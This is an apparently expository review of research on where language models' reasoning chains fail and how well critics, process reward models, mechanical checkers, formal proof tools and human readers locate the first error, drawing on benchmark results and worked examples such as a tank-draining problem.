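Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated logic questions from small hierarchies of categories. In one question, every cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is a mammal and no carnivore is herbivorous, and the model must decide whether it is true that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. Other questions replaced the animals with invented words such as "wumpus", so that the model could not rely on real-world knowledge. The sentences follow a fixed grammar, so a program could turn each line of a chain into a logical formula and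 test whether it followed from the lines before it. The program also compared each line with the correct proof. The line "Fae is a mammal" validly follows from "Fae is a carnivore", but Saparov and He call such a step misleading because it leads away from the question about herbivores.

In tests of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, on five-step questions that used invented words, 93.2 per cent of the model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9 per cent were invalid. When a proof failed, its first departure from the correct path was far more often a valid but misleading step than an invalid one. Some chains returned to the correct path, but this became less likely the longer they had been off it.

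A misleading step is correct in itself, so a reader could approve every line of such a chain and notice the failure only on seeing that it never proves what the question asked. InstructGPT is out of date and the proofs were short, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but later work found a related kind of failure. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) had models find routes through mazes with locked doors and compared the moves with the correct route. Llama 4 Maverick rarely invented rooms or facts, but it left out more of the necessary moves as the routes got longer. On other tasks, false steps are the main problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) sampled failed chains from 12 models on eight tasks and found that the models most often lost track of the positions of elements.

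### Where long chains go wrong

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the much longer chains of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME. They split each chain into segments at blank lines. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the chain from reaching the correct answer. The researchers recorded the onset of a failure wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

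More than 85 per cent of the failures began within the first 30 per cent of the chain, and 43.5 per cent of the failing chains contained exactly one invalid segment. Yet the failing chains were much longer than the successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the failure began. Zhu and colleagues describe this later text as locally plausible and consistent with the initial error.

A segment is labeled invalid only if it introduces an error. Later segments that reason correctly from that error count as valid, so a chain can continue at length from one and still have only one invalid segment. In the tank problem, only the misreading would be labeled invalid.

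Zhu and colleagues also measured token entropy. For a segment s, they averaged it over the segment's tokens:

H̄(s) = (1/|s|) Σ H(x_t).

Here |s| is the number of tokens in the segment and H(x_t) is the entropy at token t. Mean entropy rose sharply at the onset of a failure compared with nearby segments, and it was higher overall in invalid segments than in valid ones. A difference between averages does not show how often a valid segment has a similar spike.

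To find out whether the failures were avoidable, the researchers went back to the last valid segment and let the model continue from there several times. In more than 20 per cent of the failing chains, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so the model could evidently solve those problems. But the researchers didn't compare these continuations with fresh attempts from the question alone, which might have reached the correct answer in as many cases. The test therefore doesn't show that the valid opening was worth keeping, or that the segment where the failure began decided the outcome.

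### How far the early pattern can be trusted

The finding that errors concentrate near the start comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, working on competition mathematics. The labels also depend on how the chain ended. An error that the model later corrects is not counted, because it does not prevent the correct answer. Errors made after the chain can no longer recover are also unlikely to count, because the correct answer is already lost. Both effects make the results more likely to show a single early error ruining the chain.

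Measuring an error's position as a share of the chain adds to the effect. If an error makes the model write more, the longer chain makes the error appear earlier. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a chain of 40 segments, but only a tenth of the way through one of 200.

The maze experiments show how this can happen without any special weakness at the start. Ramezanali and colleagues found that the success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of moves L in the correct route:

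P(L) = exp(−L/L₀).

We would expect this if every move carried the same independent risk of error. The constant L₀, the route length at which success falls to about 37 per cent, was 85.7 moves for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B. With a constant risk, a model makes about the same number of moves before its first error however long the route is, so on a longer route the error comes after a smaller fraction of the route.

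There is some evidence that reasoning also goes wrong early outside mathematics. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer the best explanation for a set of observations. Across eight models, unresolved contradictions were more common in incorrect chains than in correct ones from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation.

The worked examples in the paper by Zhu and colleagues fit its account less well. They are meant to illustrate long reasoning after an early failure, but they mostly show models doubting correct work. Two of the chains have no false premise near the start. In one, a model correctly calculates that an atomic transition has a wavelength of 4.49 centimetres, then searches for a mistake because the figure seems too large. In the other, a model derives the right equations for a geometry problem but abandons them because the numbers are big.

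Zhu and colleagues used their findings to build GUARD, a program that intervenes while a model is writing. When entropy is unusually high at the start of a segment, GUARD generates three short continuations, two of which begin with "Wait," or "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. It also stops the model from starting new rounds of doubt late in the chain. On eight benchmarks, GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3 to 59.8 per cent, but only to 53.0 per cent without the late cut-off. Most of the gain depended on ending long chains, so it is weak evidence that entropy spikes identify the errors that matter.

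### How much the opening decides

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, asked how well the opening of a chain predicts its final answer. They collected 64 chains for each of 60 AIME problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They stopped the model's reasoning after this step, made it answer immediately, and counted the step as correct if the answer was right.

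The researchers excluded problems that a model always or never solved, which left 38 for the first model and 37 for the second. For the first model, final-answer accuracy dropped by 40 per cent on average when the first step was incorrect. The drop was 43 per cent on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 per cent on the easiest. The correlation between the correctness of the early and final answers was 0.60.

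These figures overstate the harm that early errors do, because the method measures how far the model has got as well as whether it has gone wrong. A first step in this sense is often long, averaging 1,355 tokens in the benchmark that Liao and colleagues built later. A chain that gives the right answer at that point may have already solved the problem, which would explain why it usually ends with the right answer. A chain that gives a wrong answer may contain no error, since the model may not have finished reasoning.

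In a second experiment, the researchers took the summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and either left the remaining value alone or changed it by 1 or 10. They then put the summary at the start of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer in 94.8 per cent of cases after the correct version and 28.5 per cent after the altered one. Qwen3-8B did so in 71.4 and 37.0 per cent of cases. These errors were planted, and they were unusual because the model was given what looked like a complete solution.

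The LaBoR benchmark comes closer to natural failure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote first steps for competition problems, and the researchers kept those that led to a wrong answer when they ended the reasoning there. They then discarded any first step from which that model or a 14-billion-parameter model could continue to the right answer. This left one faulty first step for each of 53 problems. Eight open models tried each problem twice, once from scratch and once continuing from the faulty step.

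The faulty opening lowered the accuracy of seven models by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six problems out of 53. The eighth and most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2 per cent of the problems in both conditions. These losses are much smaller than the earlier figure of 40 per cent suggests, and the comparison is fairer because each model was given the same problems with and without the faulty opening. However, the problems were very hard, so the weaker models had little accuracy to lose. All the openings also came from one small model, so most of the models were tested on another model's errors.

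Jia and Mu's planted errors showed a similar pattern, propagating in 33.5 per cent of continuations when they came early and 22.5 per cent when they came late, but task difficulty mattered more than position.

### Whether later reflection changes the answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this extra text. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible answer. Kang and colleagues call the text between one such line and the next a reflection, and they recorded whether the answer changed between the two lines.

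Over 90 per cent of reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of all tokens but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2 per cent figure understates how often models correct wrong answers, because it includes reflections on answers that were already right. A better measure divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a net rate, since some right answers also become wrong. The table shows it for four of the models on AIME 2025, one of the hardest sets, and MATH500, the easiest.

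| Model | AIME 2025, first and final accuracy | Net share of wrong answers put right | MATH500, first and final accuracy | Net share of wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.8%, 35.4% | 2% | 85.2%, 90.8% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9%, 70.8% | 9% | 92.2%, 97.4% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.5%, 77.0% | 10% | 90.9%, 93.9% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 85.8%, 86.2% | 3% | 95.2%, 98.4% | 67% |

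So models correct a good share of their wrong first answers on easy problems but very few on hard ones. The figures for MATH500 may be somewhat too high. People who checked a sample of the marked answers accepted 94 per cent of them, and a wrongly marked line can make a sound chain look like one that recovered from an error. The study also leaves out corrections models make before they first reach an answer. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote nearly 12,000 tokens before that point, and text of that length could contain many errors and corrections.

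Other changes of direction are no better as a sign that a model has corrected an error. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that shifts in the middle of a chain were rare and generally went with lower accuracy. In *AbductionBench*, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty around the midpoint were more common in incorrect chains. Because a model may reconsider more often when it is already having difficulty, neither result shows that reconsidering makes its answers worse.

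Some chains fail after reaching a correct solution. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which a player combines given numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step into a standard form, and a program tracked what the chain had established and whether a solution was still reachable. Between a sixth and a third of the failing chains contained a complete correct solution. The model then kept searching or checking, and most of these chains ended with a wrong answer or ran out of space. An early error does not explain these failures.

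### Why a plausible continuation hides a false premise

At least on hard problems, models usually continue plausibly after a wrong start and seldom replace a wrong answer. They often miss the faulty step. Li and colleagues found that, on every task, Qwen3-8B's own checks caught fewer than a third of the steps that contradicted what the chain had established. Such steps led to most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones. However, the studies that label individual steps used small models. Stronger models may recover more often, as Qwen3-235B-A22B did on LaBoR.

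A plausible continuation makes an error hard for a reader to detect, because sound reasoning from a false premise looks just like sound reasoning from a true one. A reader who checks only that each step follows from the one before can show at most that the answer is right if the first step is right, since this check doesn't test the first step itself.

The error can be as small as one wrong sign, as in a LaBoR problem that places a point E on the line through C and D. D is between E and C, and the distance from D to E is 2, so the distance from E to C is CD + 2. The model wrote CD − 2, then went on sensibly to discuss the circle in the problem and where to put the coordinate axes. To find the error, a reader has to go back to the question and work out the order of the points.

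A premise can also come from the chain itself. In a logic puzzle that Li and colleagues describe, the model splits the problem into two cases at step 66, and at step 90 it contradicts the assumption of the case it is working on. A reader who compares step 90 only with its neighbours can miss this, because the assumption is 24 steps back. A process reward model, which is trained to score each step, missed the error and instead flagged step 112, where the reasoning model correctly gave up the case.

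Even a reader who notices that something is wrong may blame the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. Their method checks whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and whether it provides a valid basis for the next one. When the two checks give conflicting results, the method examines that part of the chain more closely and then looks for the step that best explains the conflict.

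In the tank problem, suppose the model concludes that 40 litres are left and then adds a check: "After the first round there are 60 litres, and a quarter of 60 is 15, so 45 should be left." The check contradicts the earlier conclusion. A reader who goes through the chain in order and stops at the first conflict would reject the check, which is correct, and keep the misreading that caused the conflict.

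## Checking each written step: critics, reward models, mechanical checks and human readers

A detector has to work out what each step claims and check it against the question and the earlier steps to trace the answer of 40 litres back to the misreading. Language models, specialised reward models, equation checkers, proof checkers and people can all try to do this. How well they do depends on the length and difficulty of the chain, and on whether they must identify the faulty step or only reject the solution.

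### How critics and reward models judge a step

A critic is a language model that reads a chain and reports whether and where it goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues gave critics each problem with its solution in numbered paragraphs, and let them reason at length before naming the first error. One problem asks for an angle between 0 and 180 degrees that has the same cosine as 568 degrees. The solution correctly reduces 568 degrees to 208, then wrongly states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, tested the identity at 30 degrees, got opposite signs for the two sides, and returned the number of that paragraph.

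A critic's prompt defines what counts as an error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces a prompt that counts any step built on an earlier error as incorrect too. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a chain step by step while another model is writing it. Its prompt lists six kinds of fault, including misinterpretation, invalid logic, false calculation and endless repetition, and requires the monitor to quote the faulty words. To limit false alarms, the monitor judges only the newest step. It must also ignore guesses and questions, because a model that is exploring an idea has not yet asserted it.

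The list of faults helped some models much more than others. With Gemini 3 Flash as the critic, the monitor located the first error in 92.0 per cent of 600 faulty chains, compared with 59.3 per cent without the list. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it did so in 90.3 per cent with the list and 88.8 per cent without it. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary reasoning, because two thirds of the chains came from models that the researchers had deliberately disrupted, often in conspicuous ways. Gemini 3 Flash located 95 per cent of the calculation errors but only 77 per cent of the logical fallacies.

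A process reward model scores each step without first writing a critique. Zheng and colleagues built one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model for mathematics. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs right or wrong, then trained the model on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human-labeled steps. The model predicts at the line break that ends each step. To locate an error, they take the first step that the model classifies as wrong, or the first whose score falls below a threshold.

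Human labels are expensive, so some developers estimate them from sampled continuations. For Math-Shepherd, one of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, a language model continued each solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer determined the step's label. Suppose a model continues from the misreading in the tank chain, rereads the question and reaches the correct answer of 45 litres in five of eight attempts. The misreading then gets an estimated value of 0.625. On a hard problem, a correct step can get a low value because the sampled model cannot finish the solution. Such labels measure one model's chance of success from a step, which is only loosely related to whether the step is true.

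### What the scores measure

First-error accuracy is the share of chains for which a detector names exactly the step that the annotators marked. Naming the step before or after it counts as a miss. Most test sets also contain sound chains, so Zheng and colleagues compute the accuracy a on flawed chains and the accuracy b on sound ones, then combine them in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

If half the chains are flawed and a detector approves all of them, its plain accuracy is 50 per cent but its F1 is zero. In most other fields, F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of errors that are flagged. Papers on error detection use both versions, so F1 scores from two papers may not measure the same thing.

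A detector can also score well by relying on where errors usually occur. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of runs by AI agents on scientific tasks, 68.1 per cent of first errors fall on the first step. A program that always names this step would get that score without reading anything, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. This concentration is partly due to how the researchers set up the agents. Errors in *ProcessBench* also tend to come early, so a fair test compares a critic with the best score possible from always giving the same answer.

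### Short solutions and olympiad proofs

BIG-Bench Mistake was an early test of this kind. Its logical deduction and multistep arithmetic parts together contain 600 chains, 509 of them with an error. According to Theron, its creators found that models could not locate reasoning errors but could correct them when given the location.

*ProcessBench* followed in 2024 with 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. GPT-4o had an F1 of 79.2 on GSM8K and 53.5 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The best critic, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, averaged 87.9 across the four sets. The reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels averaged 56.5, while Math-Shepherd's reward model averaged 31.5. Part of this gap may come from the different base models, but the other reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math also did worse, averaging 42.1 or less.

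The easier half of *ProcessBench*, drawn from GSM8K and MATH, is now largely solved. Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 of these solutions. It located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step of it in 94, and accepted 97 of 100 error-free ones, for an F1 of about 91. But Opus 5.5 was given the reference solution and answer, which a text-only detector would lack. In 2024, o1-mini reached F1 scores of 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH without them. Some of Opus 5.5's misses probably reflect borderline labels, since it is a much stronger model and had more information, yet did no better.

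Critics do much worse on proofs by strong models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 incorrect, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without proper justification. In 78.5 per cent of cases the problem is open-ended, so there is no short answer to compare. The table shows how the F1 for locating the first error fell for models tested on both benchmarks.

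| Detector | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (critic) | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (critic) | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (critic) | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (reward model) | 42.1 | 8.4 |

Weak detectors failed mainly because they approved nearly every step. Llama's F1 and its average accuracy of 49.4 per cent imply that it located about 1 per cent of the first errors and approved about 98 per cent of the sound solutions. GPT-5, the best of the 29 detectors, scored 89.5 for judging whether a whole solution was sound but 69.7 for locating the first error, so even a strong critic often detected that a solution was wrong without finding where it first went wrong.

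Scores from 2026 show no clear advance on *Hard2Verify*. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports an F1 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4 on judging every step, compared with 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 had scored 85.8 on the same task a year earlier, but the two-point gap means little because the test covers 200 solutions and the settings differed. Opus 4.6 had a precision of 81.7 per cent but a recall of 62.5 per cent, so it missed over a third of the faulty steps. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what the best critics of late 2026 can do.

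### Long chains and agent runs

Most solutions in *ProcessBench* have fewer than ten steps, while a reasoning model can write hundreds of sentences. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench to test critics on these longer chains. Its labels cover sections rather than sentences and leave out errors that the model may have corrected later. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) therefore relabelled 13 of the chains in *When the Chain Breaks*. These chains contain 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 make a checkable claim.

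With a prompt from BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-5 found 65.8 per cent of the errors in these sentences (recall), and 43.2 per cent of its flags were correct (precision). With a prompt adapted from DeltaBench, it found only 4.1 per cent of the errors. Thirteen chains are too few for a precise estimate, but the large difference suggests that a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the critic.

Runs by tool-using agents are even harder to check, since a step can be a search, a command or a message to a customer. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs, in which two experts labelled each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Steps that depended on an error also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 20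 models, matched the experts on 81.6 per cent of steps and on the first error in 65.8 per cent of runs. The second figure includes runs without errors, where a model is correct if it finds none. The models tended to label too many steps helpful, and neutral steps were the hardest to classify.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on longer runs of 20 to 200 steps. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, counts a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. No model located the first mistake in more than 26.8 per cent of the software engineering runs or 32.3 per cent of the computer-use runs. The models found it easier to judge only whether a run had failed, but each was biased towards either flagging too many good runs or missing real failures.

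A verifier with only 4 billion parameters, trained on the researchers' annotations, beat all six. It may have won partly by learning the annotators' conventions about what counts as the first mistake, which the other models had to infer from a prompt. But using it to choose the best of several runs, which doesn't depend on those conventions, also raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent.

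Results also depend on what the detector is told beforehand, and checking a stated requirement is evidently much easier than finding an unspecified error. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 was told that all 126 runs had failed and named the decisive mistake in 45.2 per cent of them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives models explicit criteria and asks whether a run met each one. On the criteria about process, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.96.

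### Finding the error or solving the problem again

A critic that solves the tank problem itself can reject the answer of 40 litres without understanding the mistake. It could then name a step just by finding the first number that differs from its own solution. This is a legitimate way to check an answer, but it works only on problems the critic can solve.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) comes close to separating the two abilities by scoring each judgement of a mathematical proof twice. The first score requires only the right verdict. The second also requires the critic to give a reason and a location that agree with the experts' notes, and another model judges whether they do.

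| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Averaged over the models in the study, the stricter requirement lowered accuracy on flawed proofs by 12.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 cited the wrong flaw in about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but it gave the right reason in over nine of ten cases. A critic that rejects more proofs will sometimes be right by luck, so counting only its correct verdicts overstates how many errors it has found.

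The same study gives some evidence that solving and checking are different skills. Claude Opus 4.8 did at least as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing proofs, yet it caught barely half as many flawed ones. However, Fan and colleagues found that models that judged final outcomes well also tended to judge steps well, with a correlation of 0.81 across models. This is consistent with critics checking the answer first, but it would also appear if stronger models were better at both tasks.

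Some detectors are designed to solve the problem again. SelfCheck generates each step again and compares the result with the original. When Wang and colleagues compared it with their monitor, SelfCheck located only 33.1 per cent of the first errors, because the new step often repeated the mistake.

Separate attempts at the whole problem are more likely to differ. In *ExComm* (2026), four agents using the same model worked in parallel on competition mathematics and on general research questions. When one agent made an error, it conflicted with another agent's work in 71.5 per cent of cases in mathematics and 67.0 per cent in research. The agents shared the same mistake in 5.6 and 13.6 per cent of cases respectively, and in the rest the other agents' work did not address the point. Comparing attempts can therefore expose most errors, but a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. *ExComm*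 uses calculations and web searches to decide. A cleaner test of critics would count the errors they find in problems they cannot solve.

### Equations that are all true

A program can check arithmetic without understanding the problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested this kind of check on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that answered only 27.8 per cent of the GSM8K test questions correctly. The program extracted every equation from a chain and used algebra software to check whether it was true. Only 32.9 per cent of the failed chains contained a false equation that the program could locate, and in 51.6 per cent of those the false equation was the first step. So only 16 per cent of the failed chains had a correct opening followed by a false equation.

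In one question, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, and every number comes from the question or an earlier line. The error is the first multiplication, which has no meaning in the story.

Hegde combined the equation check with word frequencies and with tests of whether the chain used the numbers in the question, gave each value a source and computed the requested quantity. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.741. It flagged 18.3 per cent of the correct chains but only 12 per cent of those that carried out a wrong plan correctly, so between these two groups a flag was slight evidence that the chain was correct. A person who reads the question can see from the text that multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs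 eaten is wrong, but these checks can't detect that.

The exact proportions may not hold for better models, but arithmetic and algebra errors were also a minority of the failures that Yoshida and colleagues classified for the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B. In both cases, a perfect calculator would have missed most failures.

Hegde also tried a check that needs another answer from the model. A program turns the chain into a formula, changes one number in the question and compares the formula's result with the model's new answer. When the price of an egg rose from $2 to $5, the formula from the faulty chain gave $205, but the model answered $450. Among the 847 chains Hegde could test, agreement raised the chance that a chain was correct from 31.6 to 60.6 per cent. Disagreement was weaker evidence, since it occurred for 83.6 per cent of the wrong chains but also for 45.5 per cent of the correct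 ones. A model that applied the same wrong plan to both versions of the question would pass the test.

### From logic solvers to formal proof

A program can check more than arithmetic only if the steps are in a formal language. In Chen and colleagues' system, a language model identifies the earlier sentences that each claim depends on and translates them into logical formulas. Z3, a program for solving logical constraints, then tests whether the claim follows, and a separate tool looks up factual claims on the web. On the 13 relabelled chains, the system found 80.1 per cent of the errors, more than GPT-5 alone, but only 30.6 per cent of its flags were correct. Ordinary prose leaves out obvious assumptions, and the solver rejects any step that depends on an unstated assumption. A faulty translation can also make a sound step fail.

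In Lean, the author writes the whole proof in a formal language, so individual steps don't need to be translated. A small program then checks every step against fixed rules, using only the text. If the proof passes and contains no placeholders or extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, regardless of the author's confidence, reputation or hidden states.

Of the errors in the tank problem, Lean would catch the false claim that a quarter of 60 is 12. It would also reject the inference that two successive quarters make a half, and it would not accept a bare answer without a proof. The misreading could still survive. A model that misunderstands the question might state the theorem as

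80 − 2 × (80 / 4) = 40,

which is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The question actually calls for

(80 − 80/4) − (80 − 80/4)/4 = 45.

Lean can verify either equation, but it cannot check which one expresses the question, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original wording. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem of a few lines can have a proof of many pages. The comparison is harder when the statement relies on long definitions, because an error in any of them can change what the theorem means.

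### How well people read chains

Chen and colleagues also studied human readers. They first showed nine experienced users a chain with errors and asked them to find the faulty steps and explain them. The users found the text long and repetitive, and had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model revised earlier steps. Several searched the web to check a claim. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, an interface that marks suspicious sentences and draws links between each claim and its premises.

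Sixteen people used the tool to diagnose two chains. One, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step calculation. She followed the marked links back from the answer and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the thousands digit. Another participant noticed that a model had expressed doubt when it first recalled a baseball statistic but later treated it as fact. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study did not measure how often they found the right step, and it had no comparison group that read the plain text. The high ratings are therefore weak evidence that the tool helps people read chains more accurately.

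Annotation records give a better idea of how hard the task is. Zheng and colleagues employed experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, and gave them reference solutions after they hesitated over problems they did not know how to solve. The researchers still discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions being checked, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 66.7 per cent of those from GSM8K but only 47.8 per cent of those from Omni-MATH. For sound solutions, the figures were 95.9 and 80.1 per cent.

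Careful reading is also slow. Pandit and colleagues report more than 500 hours of work on 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review, even though their annotators had the official solutions.

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two annotators who located the first mistake in agent runs reached a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts in *AgentProcessBench* agreed on 89.1 per cent of step labels, but they had seen suggestions from three language models. Another group labelled 100 runs without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1 per cent of steps.

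Two readers can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy. Most of these readers also had reference solutions, which an ordinary user lacks. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an unaided person would find the first error, but they suggest that even experts would find it well below 100 per cent of the time on difficult mathematics.

### What false alarms cost

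A low rate of false flags can still be a serious problem in a long chain. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct steps, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step in a correct 50-step chain is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a critic wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct steps, and its false flags are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 64 per cent of correct 50-step chains, and so reject them. To reject only 5 per cent, it could wrongly flag only about one correct step in a thousand. False flags probably cluster, for example in chains with unfamiliar notation, so the critic would reject fewer correct chains than this calculation suggests. If all the false flags fell in the same few chains, the share rejected could be as low as 2 per cent.

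False-alarm rates per chain and per step are easy to confuse. The monitor by Wang and colleagues flagged 2.07 per cent of the correct chains in *ProcessBench*, which average about seven steps. If false alarms are independent across steps, this is a rate of about 0.3 per cent per step, which would lead the monitor to flag about 14 per cent of correct 50-step chains. The same monitor flagged 5.75 per cent of the correct chains in BIG-Bench Mistake, so the rate also depends on the material.

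How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. If the model simply tries again, a retry can repair a wrong answer but also spoil a right one. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, and π the share of flags that are correct. Hegde shows that replacing every flagged answer improves accuracy only if

π > D / (R + D).

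In the experiment with LLaMA-2, the detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers as wrong, and 473 of those flags (87.6 per cent) were correct. Retries fixed 58 of the 473 wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, a net gain of eight. To break even, 85.9 per cent of the flags had to be correct, so the detector passed only narrowly. A stronger model would spoil fewer right answers, so the detector could raise more false alarms and still break even. A person who inspects a flagged step can also dismiss a false alarm without changing the answer, which is why Chen and colleagues accepted many false flags in return for missing fewer errors.

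## Signs of failure in wording, length and order of steps

Checking every step of a long chain is slow and tends to produce false alarms. A faster kind of text-only detector measures features of the writing without checking whether the steps are true, so it works only if wrong chains look different from right ones. The usual features are the length of the chain, hedges such as "maybe", repetition, counts of particular words, the model's stated confidence when the prompt requests it, and the order of planning, calculation, checking and conclusion.

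In the tank chain, such a detector would find three short steps, no hedges, no repetition and a direct route from question to answer, none of which suggests that the chain is wrong. These features also cannot show where an error is, so researchers mostly use them to predict whether the final answer is wrong.

A feature of the written reasoning can predict wrong answers because it reflects an attempt that went badly, a hard question, or the recognisable style of a weak model. All three kinds of feature help someone decide which answers to double-check, but only the first helps them choose between two answers that one model gave to the same question.

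### Why length points in opposite directions

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) ranked answers by chain length alone, treating longer chains as more suspect. For OpenThinker2-32B, an open reasoning model, the AUROC averaged 0.73 over ten sets of questions and ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. Length was much less useful for the ordinary model it was built from, so they conclude that reasoning training creates the signal.

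*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for models without it. According to the paper, the signal depends instead on whether the task produces answers of very different lengths. When the researchers fitted the signal on one benchmark and applied it to another, the AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but that the lengths of right and wrong chains overlapped too much, even within a benchmark, to show whether a particular chain was wrong.

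The relationship between the length of a reasoning chain and its accuracy varies by model and by test. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), the number of steps correlated with success on hard programming tasks at 0.79 for one model, at 0.22 for o3-mini, and only weakly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 lost 6.2 per cent of its accuracy on Omni-MATH for every additional 1,000 words. Length made no difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the model answered only about 9 per cent correctly.

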